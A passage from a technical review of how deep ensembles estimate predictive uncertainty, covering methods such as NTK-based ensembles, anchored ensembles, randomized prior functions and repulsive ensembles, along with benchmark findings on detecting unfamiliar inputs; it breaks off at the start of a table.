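The initial function has covariance K, but training spreads corrections according to T. If training changed only the last layer, T would equal K, and V(x) would be the posterior variance of a GP with kernel K. Training the earlier layers adds a second term to T that has no counterpart in the initial function's variance. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) aims to remove this mismatch.

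He and colleagues add the missing variance by hand. For each member they draw a second set of random weights, set its last-layer weights to zero, and call the result θ*. They then define a function

δ(x) = ∇f₀(x) · θ*

and add it to the member's output. Training adjusts f but never δ. In a wide network δ has covariance T − K and is independent of f₀, so the sum f₀ + δ starts with covariance T. Replacing K with T in the formula for V(x) leaves

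T(x, x) − T(x, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ T(X, x),

which is the posterior variance of a GP with kernel T. If the observations are noisy, the main version of the method also adds random noise to each member's targets and penalises the distance from the initial weights. In the linear example above, the noisy targets would raise the standard deviation at (1, 0) from 0.024 to the correct 0.156.

They proved that, for infinitely wide networks, their ensemble's variance is at least as large as an ordinary deep ensemble's, which is at least as large as that of an ensemble with only its last layer trained. Every row of the table follows this order. They also wrote that nobody can say in general when the larger variance helps, because real models are always misspecified. Their method would not help Gal's ensemble, because the derivatives of a bump also fade with distance. For a bump network with finite-variance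 centres and no output bias, T(x, x) therefore goes to zero as K(x, x) does.

Their first test used 20 noisy points from the curve x sin x, in two clusters. Each ensemble had 20 networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The S-shaped units they chose have exact formulas for K and T, so He and colleagues could compare each ensemble with the exact posterior. Only their own ensemble matched the posterior's variance. The ordinary ensemble was more confident than the posterior and was overconfident outside the clusters.

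On a dataset of flight delays in date order, they trained ensembles of five networks on the first 700,000 flights and tested them on batches that started at different later points. The modified ensemble did slightly worse when the test flights resembled the training flights and better as the two became less similar, which is what one would expect from a method that widens every prediction.

The largest gain came with ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST. He and colleagues mixed the test digits with images from NotMNIST, a set of letters, and counted every prediction on a letter as an error. Among predictions with confidence above 0.6, the modified ensemble's error was over 15% lower than that of any other ensemble, but its error on the digits was about 0.2% higher.

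The ordinary ensembles in these experiments had weight decay towards zero, while the main version of the modified ensemble had a pull towards its initial weights, so some of that version's advantage could come from avoiding decay towards zero. But a second version, whose penalty did pull the trained weights towards zero, also beat the ordinary ensembles on the letters. Both versions also beat ensembles that had a pull towards their initial weights but no δ, so the added function seems to matter on the letters.

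The modification made no clear difference for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. He and colleagues trained their classifiers by regression onto the class labels, so the result also depended on the scale of those labels, which affects how confident the predictions are. When all the methods used the same fixed scale, the modified ensemble did better on the house numbers but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Since δ is random and never trained, its size relative to the labels is another prior assumption that someone has to choose.

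### Disagreement that comes from finite width

In a finite network the tangent kernel is also random, so two members that started from the same function could still differ after training. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates the effects of the random kernel and the random initial function. One term in the variance comes from the initial function and approaches V(x) as width grows. Another comes from the kernel alone, and a third appears only when both are random.

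Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a model in which the initial function contributes nothing. Each member has D hidden units with random incoming weights that never change. The outgoing weights start at zero, and training adjusts only those. There are more hidden units than training examples (D > N), so many settings of the outgoing weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent reaches the one with the smallest weights. In the linear example, every member would have w₀ = 0 but would receive the inputs through its own random hidden units.

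Dern and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the hidden units, the average of infinitely many such members equals a single infinitely wide network. The ensemble's variance is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network. They interpret this variance as a measure of how much the prediction would change with a larger network, which is not a standard notion of uncertainty.

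It can still be proportional to one. If the outputs of each hidden unit at different inputs are jointly Gaussian, the variance is

r²(x) · yᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ y / (D − N − 1),

where r²(x) is the posterior variance of a GP with kernel K and noise-free observations. The rest of the formula is the same at every x, so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the GP does. The size of the variance is another matter. If the GP itself generated the training outputs, yᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ y would be N on average. With 6 training points and 200 hidden units, the ensemble's standard deviation would then be about 18% of the GP's, and with 2,000 units about 5%.

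Unlike V(x), this formula depends on the training outputs y. If every training output is zero, the smallest outgoing weights that fit them are also zero, so all members output zero and the variance is zero at every input, however far from the data. This is the same zero variance as in Gal's example, but it does not require bumps.

Real hidden units are not Gaussian in this sense. The output of a ReLU unit with one input and an offset is a straight line where the unit is active, so its values at two points there determine the rest. Its value at a test input therefore depends on its values at the training inputs, and the variance is no longer r²(x) times a constant.

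Dern and colleagues give a minimal example with one training point and one hidden unit. Up to scaling, the unit's output at the training point is ±3 or ±4. At one test input, the unpredictable part of the unit's output appears only when its output at the training point is ±3, and at another only when it is ±4. The GP posterior variance is the same at both test inputs, but the ensemble's variance is 16/9 times as large at the first, because the unit's outgoing weight is larger when its output at the training point is ±3.

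They also tested actual ReLU units, using 6 training points from a sine curve and an ensemble of 20,000 networks with 200 units each. The ensemble's variance differed substantially from the GP's posterior variance across the input range. The same happened with S-shaped units and with two inputs. The datasets were tiny, partly for numerical stability, and the variances were compared by eye. These experiments show that the two quantities differ, but not how often the difference would mislead someone.

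Dern and colleagues also tested the link with network size on fully trained ReLU networks, using 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. As the members became wide enough to fit the data exactly, the ensemble's predictions moved closer to those of one large network. But two separately trained ensembles agreed with each other more closely than either did with a large network, which the theory does not predict. Dern and colleagues suspected that large single networks are less stable to train.

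Their interpretation of the variance should not carry over unchanged to ordinary deep ensembles. In their model, the disagreement between networks shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D and disappears at infinite width. Networks that start from random functions, as He and colleagues' do, still disagree at infinite width, so making them larger would not remove that part of the variance.

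## Experiments that give each member its own prior

If the members of an ensemble agree far from the data because their priors have no variance there, adding prior variance should make them disagree again. Several groups have built ensembles that do this, most of them to improve uncertainty estimates in general rather than to test Gal's argument. Their results are still relevant to the argument, which also implies that a random prior can't help at inputs where its own variance has faded.

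### Anchored ensembles

*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* develops the method that Pearce and colleagues had compared with exact inference in 2018, under the name "anchored ensembling". Before training, each member draws a random value from the prior for each of its weights. These values are its anchors, and they stay fixed. Member m then minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₘ(xᵢ))² + (1/N) Σⱼ (s²/τⱼ²)(θₘⱼ − aₘⱼ)²,

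where N is the number of training examples, s² is the noise variance, τⱼ² is the prior variance of weight j, θₘⱼ is the weight's current value and aₘⱼ is its anchor. Setting every anchor to zero gives ordinary weight decay, and leaving out the second sum gives an unregularised ensemble.

In the earlier linear example, random anchors gave the right variance at the input the data did not constrain and too little at the training input. The theory, which treats the prior and the effect of the data on the weights as Gaussian, explains both results. Suppose the data leave a weight with a fraction e of its prior variance. The trained weight is then e times the anchor plus (1 − e) times the value that fits the data best. Only the anchor differs between members, so the variance across members is e² times the prior variance, when it should be e times.

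If the data don't constrain the weight, e is 1 and the ensemble's variance is exactly right. If the data remove half the prior variance, the ensemble gives a quarter of it instead of half. The mean is correct in every case.

Drawing the anchors from a distribution with 1/e times the prior variance would correct the shortfall. At the training input of the linear example, that factor is 41. But e differs between weights, and nobody knows it in advance for a real network, so the method draws the anchors from the prior itself.

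The shortfall also disappears when two weights can compensate for each other exactly. In one small example, two hidden units are active at only one of two training points, so the data determine only a weighted sum of their outgoing weights. The exact posterior variances of those weights were 0.169 and 0.338, and anchoring gave 0.166 and 0.338. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* suggests that real networks contain many such weights, which would explain why its ensembles came so close to exact inference. On Boston house prices, the gap between an anchored ensemble and the matching ReLU GP shrank as the networks got wider and the ensemble got larger, but a small gap remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

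Anchoring each member to its own draw from the prior can't produce variance far from the origin if the prior's variance shrinks to zero there. The draws agree in that region, so pulling the members towards them leaves the members in agreement, as in the RBF plots from 2018.

### Where anchoring reduced confidence

Pearce's group trained ensembles of five ReLU networks on eight of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, the clothing images used in the earlier comparison of weight decay. The table adds the anchored ensemble and two more sets of test images to that comparison. It shows the share of predictions in which one class had a probability of at least 90%.

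| Test images | Unregularised | Pulled towards zero | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing classes left out of training | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| Distorted clothing | 36.4% | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| Colour photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

The noise images are far from the training data as well as unfamiliar, which is rare for image inputs. Half had pixel values drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, and the other half had about four pixels set to 50 and the rest to 0. If the clothing pixels lay between 0 and 1, as is usual, no two clothing images could be more than 28 units apart. The Gaussian images typically lie about 56 units from an all-black image, and the other noise images about 99.

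Anchoring was not clearly better or worse than weight decay on the classes left out of training, sneakers and trousers. It did slightly better on sneakers (57.8% against 58.9%) and worse on trousers (32.5% against 26.9%), but the standard errors over five runs were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

This pattern fits the theory. Sneakers and trousers light up much the same pixels as other clothing, so predictions for them depend mostly on weights that the data have fixed. Noise also lights up pixels near the border, whose weights the data hardly constrain. The distorted images give a cleaner comparison because they are all made from clothing. Inverting the brightness lights up the dark background, and anchoring cut the share of confident predictions on these images from 21.3% to 2.5%. Rotation lights up fewer new pixels, and anchoring cut the share only from 55.6% to 49.7%.

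Pearce's group found a similar result with film reviews. They trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative and then gave them strings of random words. When the words came from the whole vocabulary, the anchored ensemble was highly confident 6.1% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the ensemble with weight decay. When they came from the hundred least common words, the figures were 0.9% and 5.5%. A rare word's numerical representation receives little training, so it probably stays close to its anchor.

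Anchoring left the share of confident predictions on the clothing training data almost unchanged, at 63.1% against 63.4% with weight decay. Accuracy was also similar (88.0% against 87.8%), though the unregularised ensemble reached 89.0%. However, the share of confident predictions reflects each member's own confidence as well as the disagreement between members. A single network with weight decay was highly confident on only 36.4% of the noise images, and the paper gives no figure for a single anchored network.

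*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* also reports regression results on ten standard datasets. The scores are again average negative log probabilities, so lower is better. The noise column gives the estimated share of the output's variance due to noise.

| Dataset | Noise | Deep ensemble | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | 10⁻⁷ | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| Ship propulsion | 10⁻⁷ | −5.63 | −7.17 |
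| Yacht resistance | 10⁻⁷ | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Robot arm | 0.02 | −1.20 | −1.09 |
| Power plant output | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Concrete strength | 0.05 | 3.06 | 2.97 |
| Boston house prices | 0.08 | 2.41 | 2.52 |
| Protein structure | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Song release year | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 |

The deep ensembles scored better on six datasets, although some of the differences were smaller than the standard errors. The anchored ensembles did clearly better where the data had almost no noise, so that most of the total uncertainty was about the function. On noisier data, the deep ensembles could use their variance heads to model noise that varies with the input, whereas the anchored ensembles assumed constant noise.

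As in the earlier tests on standard datasets, the scores are little help in judging uncertainty far from the training data. They may not be a good test of uncertainty near it either. A single network with one constant variance scored 0.57 on energy use, better than either ensemble. Pearce's group said this "raises questions over the validity of the benchmarks".

### A fixed random function in each member

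In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave each member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's output is fₘ(x) + pₘ(x), where pₘ is the fixed network, and training adjusts only fₘ so that the sum fits the data.

In a linear model with a penalty on the weights of fₘ, adding pₘ is equivalent to anchoring. If fₘ has weights w and pₘ has weights aₘ, the combined weights are w + aₘ, so the penalty |w|² is the squared distance of the combined weights from aₘ. Osband and colleagues proved that both methods give exact posterior draws in this case if each member also trains on targets with the right amount of added noise.

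With nonlinear networks, adding a function has an advantage over anchoring: the prior can be of a different kind from the trained network. Gal's example needs exactly this. Take the earlier case of one bump at 0 and one observation there, with noise variance 0.025. Each member trains only the height of its bump, with a penalty of 0.025 times the height squared and noise added to its target. The fixed function pₘ could be another bump at 0 with a height drawn from N(0, 1), or it could be a draw from a GP with the SE kernel, length-scale 1 and prior variance 1. A very large ensemble then has these standard deviations:

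| x | pₘ is a bump at 0 | pₘ is a draw from the GP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

The last column equals the posterior standard deviation of the GP in the first worked example. At x = 0 the trained bump cancels most of the random function pₘ, but by x = 3 the bump has faded and pₘ remains. The trained part is still an RBF network that outputs almost zero at x = 3, so the earlier ensemble lacked variance there because its prior did. If pₘ also fades away from the data, the ensemble's variance again shrinks toward zero.

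Even a prior that doesn't fade can fail to make the members disagree outside the training data, because the trained network can cancel it there. Suppose pₘ and the true function are both straight lines, and fₘ learns linear functions correctly. Then every member learns the same sum everywhere. That agreement is correct in this case, but it shows that disagreement depends on how fₘ extrapolates as well as on pₘ.

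Osband and colleagues wanted their method to improve exploration in reinforcement learning. They pointed out that when an agent has never received a reward, a bootstrap ensemble "may simply learn to predict zero for *all* states", because every resample of the data contains only zeros. This is the same output as in Gal's example, but distance from the data doesn't cause it. A random prior function makes some members predict a positive reward in places the agent hasn't visited, which gives the agent a reason to go there.

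Osband and colleagues tested this on a grid with N rows, in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. The agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty, so random exploration needs about 2ᴺ attempts. They trained ensembles of 20 small networks on grids of up to 60 rows. An ensemble with prior functions solved the large grids, and the time it needed grew roughly as N³. The plain bootstrap did not scale to the large grids, and neither did a bootstrap that pulled each member's weights towards their random initial values.

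The second method failed even though it matches prior functions in a linear model. Osband and colleagues suggested that a penalty on a large number of weights does little to control the output. Another, simpler reason may be that gradient descent already leaves the weights that the data don't affect at their initial values, so pulling them towards those values changes little. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, the results improved when the anchors were drawn separately from the initial weights.

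Prior functions also helped in two harder tasks. In one, the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, and was penalized for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. In the other, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, hundreds of steps can pass between rewards. Prior functions made a large difference there, though the average covers just three runs. These results are good evidence that the members disagreed usefully about unvisited states, but they don't show whether the disagreement was the right size. On the grid, the program represented each state by a single 1 among zeros, so any two states were equally distant and at right angles, like the training and test inputs of the linear example, and the unvisited states were not far from the visited ones.

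### Priors alone or priors with noisy data

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) tests whether prior functions are enough without resampled or noisy data. It compares an ensemble with only random initialisation, one with prior functions, and one with both prior functions and bootstrapping.

Their theory covers linear regression with many members. With random initialisation alone, the members are identical, because the loss has a single minimum. With both additions and the right settings, the ensemble matches the exact posterior. With prior functions alone, it generally can't. If T is the number of training examples, γᵢ is the ratio of signal to noise in direction i, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios, then an ensemble with the right mean differs from the posterior by at least

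½ Σᵢ ln((1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ)),

measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions. For 100 examples and two directions with ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.79. If the ratios are equal, it is zero.

The reason is again the e² shortfall. Widening the random priors can correct it for one value of e, but not for several at once. An ensemble that must be right both near the data, where e is small, and in directions the data don't reach, where e is 1, also needs noisy targets. If only distant inputs matter, random priors alone may be adequate.

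Dwaracherla and colleagues then trained neural networks to classify synthetic data and CIFAR-10 photographs. Random initialisation alone improved on a single network, which the linear theory would not predict, and prior functions and bootstrapping brought significant further gains. The benefit of prior functions appeared mainly in joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once. Only a joint score can distinguish two ensembles that have the same variance at each of two inputs when the members' errors at those inputs are correlated in one ensemble and independent in the other. This may be why earlier work that scored one input at a time, including that of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, found no benefit from bootstrapping.

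### Members that repel each other

D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed repulsive ensembles in 2021. Instead of giving each member a different prior, they made the members interact during training. At each step, member m moves its weights θₘ in the direction

∇ log p(θₘ | data) − ∇ log q(θₘ), where q(θ) = (1/M) Σᵣ k(θ, θᵣ).

The first term pulls the member towards weights with a high posterior probability. The function k is a bump, so q is large where several members have similar weights, and the second term pushes those members apart. Without the second term, each member would climb to a peak of the posterior and stop there, as in an ordinary ensemble with weight decay. If the ensemble is large enough and the bump is narrow, the two terms together spread the members out over the posterior.

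A calculation for a single weight shows how narrow k must be. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with variance V and k is a Gaussian bump of width h. A very large ensemble then settles at a variance of V − h², or at zero if h² is larger than V. With h = 0.5, a weight that keeps its prior variance of 1 ends up with a variance of 0.75, while a weight with a posterior variance of 0.024 ends up with zero. A bump that is too wide therefore removes the disagreement near the data first.

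Different weights can produce the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also tried repulsion between the members' outputs at a set of inputs. In a one-dimensional regression example, this came closer to the exact posterior than repulsion between weights or an ordinary ensemble did.

At best, repulsion reproduces the posterior, so it can't correct a prior whose variance fades. For the network with one bump at 0, even a repulsive ensemble that matched the posterior exactly would report almost no variance at x = 3.

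### Decorrelating the last layer

Training several full networks takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles share one network and repeat only its last layer. The copies, or heads, receive the same features and tend to converge on the same function. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to restore disagreement among the heads with a penalty on their activations.

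Each head k first computes a short list of D numbers zₖ(x), and from these its class scores. For K heads and N training images, let Z be the table with N rows that holds all KD of these numbers for each image, after subtracting each column's average. The penalty is

(1/(KD)) ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²,

where the double bars denote the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when all the columns are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so it pushes the heads to respond differently to the same images.

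An older method makes the heads' weights, rather than their activations, point in different directions. Gillis and colleagues applied it to the layer that computes zₖ in a test with handwritten digits, and the heads' functions were as similar as they were with no penalty. Their diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 in both cases, compared with 0.520 for the penalty on activations. This supports the suggestion by Osband and colleagues that constraining the weights may have little effect on the outputs.

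The next experiment compares heads with decorrelated weights to heads with decorrelated activations, on top of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has higher mutual information than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Shared network and its accuracy | Unfamiliar images | Decorrelated weights | Decorrelated activations |
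|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 81% | Classes left out of training | 0.644 | 0.591 |
| | House numbers | 0.679 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-18, 94% | Similar photographs | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| | Digits, house numbers, textures | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| Wide ResNet, 95% | Similar photographs | 0.878 | 0.881 |
| | House numbers | 0.922 | 0.946 |

On the small network, the penalty raised the average variance of the class probabilities on familiar images from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.022 for ten separately trained networks. The probabilities also better matched how often the predictions were right. But the ensemble became worse at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Gillis and colleagues attribute this to poor features in the shared network, and the gains on the two stronger networks are consistent with that explanation.

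But a prior adds disagreement where the data leave the function undetermined, while this penalty pushes the heads to disagree on the training images themselves. Detection requires more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and raising both may not widen the gap. On ResNet-18, raising the penalty to eight times its best value lowered the two scores to 0.765 and 0.833, even though the heads kept getting more diverse.

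Even at its best, the method did no better than much simpler ones. The softmax confidence of the same ResNet-18 scored 0.859 and 0.909. The distance from an image's features to those of its 50th-nearest training image, which requires no ensemble, scored 0.887 and 0.934.

If the shared features fade with distance, every head's activations approach constants. The penalty does not affect those constants, because it subtracts the averages first. Any disagreement left far from the data then depends on the constants that ordinary training produced, just as it depends on the output biases in an RBF ensemble.

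### Treating the fading output as a warning

DUQ, short for "deterministic uncertainty quantification", doesn't try to make anything disagree. Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as a single classifier with one bump per class. For class c, it computes

K_c(x) = exp(−|W_c φ(x) − e_c|² / (2ℓ²)),

where φ(x) is the list of features that a deep network extracts from the input, W_c is a matrix of trained weights, and e_c is the centre of the class. Training pushes the value towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence.

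If an input's features are far from every centre, all of DUQ's values are close to zero, as in Gal's example. Zero is an ordinary prediction in regression, but DUQ should give every familiar input a value near 1 for some class, so values near zero for every class can only mean that the input resembles none of them. An ensemble of such classifiers would still have almost no variance there, but users don't need the variance to tell that the input is unfamiliar.

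DUQ also does not rescale its class values to add up to 1. Rescaling would destroy some of this information. Values of 0.6 and 0.6 for two classes suggest an ambiguous input, and values of 0.01 and 0.01 suggest an unfamiliar one, but both pairs would become 0.5 and 0.5.

In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation*, van Amersfoort (2022) reported that DUQ matched standard softmax classifiers in accuracy and speed and gave significantly better uncertainty estimates. DUQ works only for classification, so the thesis adds a second model, DUE, which puts a Gaussian process on the features and can also handle regression. With a squared exponential kernel, the Gaussian process has its full prior variance wherever the features are far from those of the training data.

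Both models measure distance between features, and an unfamiliar input can have features similar to those of the training data. DUQ's training includes a penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input, which makes such overlap less likely near the training data. As the input moves far away along a ray, the features of a ReLU network usually grow, which takes them away from every centre. The features of a tanh network level off, possibly close to a centre.

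Gillis and colleagues tested a detector that, like DUQ, measures unfamiliarity by the size of an output, though they did not test DUQ itself. The detector finds directions in which the features of the training images have almost no component, and flags images whose features have a large component in those directions. With the small network, it scored 0.223 on house numbers, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the photographs it should have recognised. With a stronger network, it scored 0.792. When they retrained the small network with constraints meant to preserve distances between inputs, the score on house numbers fell from 0.305 to 0.202.

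## Benchmark tests of ensemble disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that how much trained networks disagree about an unfamiliar input depends on their architecture, initial weights and penalty, so users have to check it empirically. Researchers who have done this on many standard datasets often find little disagreement, or less of it in larger networks, but usually for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. In Gal's example, by contrast, the disagreement disappears because the input is far from the training data.

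### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about nodes joined by links, such as atoms in a molecule or points on a road network. In each layer, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* compares single networks with ensembles of five on eight datasets.

In classification, the ensembles gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than single networks did, and in regression typically about 5% more. The best result was about 14%, and the comparable figure in computer vision is about 20%. Ensembles of ten networks showed almost the same pattern.

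Even these gains came mostly from better predictions. In one test on three regression datasets, the researchers kept the ensemble's average prediction but replaced its variance with the variance predicted by one randomly chosen member. The score hardly changed on two of the datasets, so disagreement between members had contributed almost nothing there. It contributed somewhat more on the third, where linked nodes tend to have different values.

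The clearest failure was on PEMS, a dataset of traffic speeds on a road network. The models had to predict the speed at unmeasured nodes. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Negative log probability | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and variance everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
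| GP on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant model but had a much worse probability score because its error bars were too narrow. On a map of the roads, the GP's uncertainty increased away from the measured nodes. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere, rather than collapsing with distance, and sometimes peaked at the measured nodes.

The paper explains the agreement by the way graph networks smooth their predictions. Consider how far one member's prediction differs from the ensemble mean at each node. This deviation is close to zero at the training nodes, because every member fits the same values there. If predictions change little between neighbours, the deviation can't grow quickly elsewhere. For members that fit the training values exactly, the variance summed over all nodes is at most

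(ρ − E) / λ.

Here ρ limits the expected roughness of the predictions, measured by the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes. E is the smallest roughness that predictions can have while fitting the training values, and λ is small if some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

This bound on disagreement from smoothing is tightest near the training data, so it doesn't imply that disagreement shrinks with distance. On a chain of nodes with a training node at one end, the same argument limits the standard deviation d steps away to √(d(ρ − E)). If ρ − E is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 after one step and 1 after a hundred. The bound for RBF networks, by contrast, is tightest far from the data.

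The paper also tests unfamiliar nodes on two datasets by training on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and testing on nodes whose neighbours have many. Predictions became much worse, and on one dataset the share of the variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. But the ensemble gave the correct answers less than 3% more probability than a single network did, a smaller gain than on ordinary test nodes. The members continued to agree even though their predictions were worse. However, the test nodes differed from the training nodes in how they were connected and were not necessarily far from them.

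### Mutual information

Most of the studies of classifiers measure disagreement by mutual information instead of variance. If p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities pₘ, the mutual information is

I(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ(x)), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

The first term, the total entropy, measures total uncertainty, and researchers usually interpret the second as aleatoric uncertainty. Their difference, the mutual information, is how much one expects to learn about the predicted class from knowing which member made the prediction. If all the members give the same probabilities, knowing the member adds no information, so the mutual information is zero.

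The examples below have two members and two classes, and use natural logarithms.

| First member's probability for class A | Second member's | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in each row, but the mutual information is large only when the members are confident and disagree. In the graph classifiers, the mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of the largest entropy a prediction can have, which is the logarithm of the number of classes.

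### Larger networks disagree less

If each member of an ensemble is the average of M separately trained networks, the variance between members falls by a factor of M. With 16 networks per member, the standard deviation falls to a quarter of its original value at every input, whether near the training data or far from it. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proved that the mutual information between such averaged members goes to zero as M grows.

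Kirsch also tested this with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, which he divided into equal groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers shrank and became slightly less useful for distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Some of this decline may have come from comparing fewer groups, since the number of groups fell from 24 to two as their size increased.

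He suggested that a large network may already work like an average of many smaller ones. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the same reason. To test whether disagreement falls with size, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits and multiplied the number of hidden units by up to 128. He used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The detection scores use the same scale as in the last-layer experiments, where 0.5 is chance.

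| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Detection by mutual information | Detection by total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The widest networks disagreed about half as much on clothing as the narrowest ones did, and a quarter as much on digits. Because disagreement fell more on digits, the clothing stood out more clearly and detection improved slightly. The result does not depend on distance from the training data.

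When disagreement falls, detection of unfamiliar inputs sometimes gets worse. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) had earlier found the same loss of epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian networks and warned that it harms detection. According to Kirsch, they found that detection declined significantly for simple networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not for those trained on MNIST.

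The evidence for Kirsch's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. He took one wide network trained on digits and searched for ten smaller networks inside it by switching off different rows and columns of its weights. The ten recovered much of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. But the search rewarded differences among them, so their diversity doesn't show that the original network was averaging over them. Kirsch wrote that the result is consistent with his hypothesis but does not prove it.

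He also linked the hypothesis to the neural tangent kernel, writing that infinitely wide networks all reach the same function regardless of their initial weights. The formula for V(x) shows that this holds only if they all start from the same function, for example if every output is initially zero.

In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in larger image networks, with 4 to 41 million weights. They trained the networks on seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST and used images from the other three as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, accuracy and detection of the unfamiliar classes improved, but the share of total entropy due to disagreement fell to about 20%. The members' average entropy was often better than mutual information at detecting the unfamiliar classes.

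Christensen and colleagues showed that part of the fall in mutual information's share of total entropy is arithmetic. Suppose four of five members are certain of class A and the fifth gives it a probability of 90%. The total entropy is 0.098 and the mutual information is 0.033, or about a third of the total. They proved that, with two classes, this is the largest share that five predictions with the same total entropy can have. With fifty members, 49 could be certain of class A and one certain of class B. The average prediction would be the same, but the share would be 100%.

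Larger networks tend to be more confident, which limits disagreement in small ensembles to a small part of the total uncertainty. In the experiments, adding members raised disagreement's share and improved detection. Christensen and colleagues corrected for the fact that small ensembles tend to underestimate mutual information, and they did not claim that arithmetic explains the whole decline.

### Disagreement that disappears during training

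Disagreement can also fall as training continues. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) observed this in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, before the work on decorrelated last layers. They trained 100 heads on one shared network and measured diversity as the variance of the class probabilities across heads, averaged over images and classes. On CIFAR-10, diversity started high and fell almost to zero.

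Their paper proposes multiplying each class probability by

1 − exp(−μ/(kσ)),

where μ is the average probability across the heads, σ is its standard deviation, and k controls how strongly disagreement reduces the probability. When σ is close to zero, the factor is close to 1 for any ordinary k. Changing k then has no effect, which is how Gillis and colleagues could tell that the heads had converged.

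The shared network probably explains much of this collapse. Once its features stop changing, each head is a linear classifier with the same inputs and the same loss. With weight decay, which the experiments used, that loss has only one minimum, so every head should end up with the same weights. Separately trained networks have different features and need not converge this way. The collapse did not occur in every experiment. Where it did, it affected ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble classified about 96% of these correctly, so much of the agreement may have been justified.

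Agreement among ensemble members isn't justified if the data don't determine the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs a problem in which the probability of a class is equally likely to be ε or 1 − ε. In a faithful ensemble, half the members would predict each value. With ε = 0.1, the mutual information would be 0.37, as in the first row of the earlier example. If all the members had converged on one prediction, the mutual information would be zero.

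### Whether ensembles detect unfamiliar images

Ensembles do detect many unfamiliar images, often better than single networks. For *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five large image networks on 200 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They tested the networks on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including objects similar to those in the training classes, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives detection scores averaged over the nine sets and separately for iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

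| Measure of uncertainty | All nine sets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
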